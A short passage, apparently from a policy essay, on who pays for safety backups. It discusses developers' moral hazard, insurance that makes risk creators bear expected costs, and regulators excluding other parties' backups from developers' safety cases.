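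It matters who pays for a backup. If a hospital buys it and a developer then takes more risk, the developer gains from a precaution that cost it nothing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using insurance to make those who create a risk bear its expected cost, but they warn that the threat of blame can lead people to conceal danger. Regulators could achieve part of the same aim by not letting developers count other people's backups in their safety cases.
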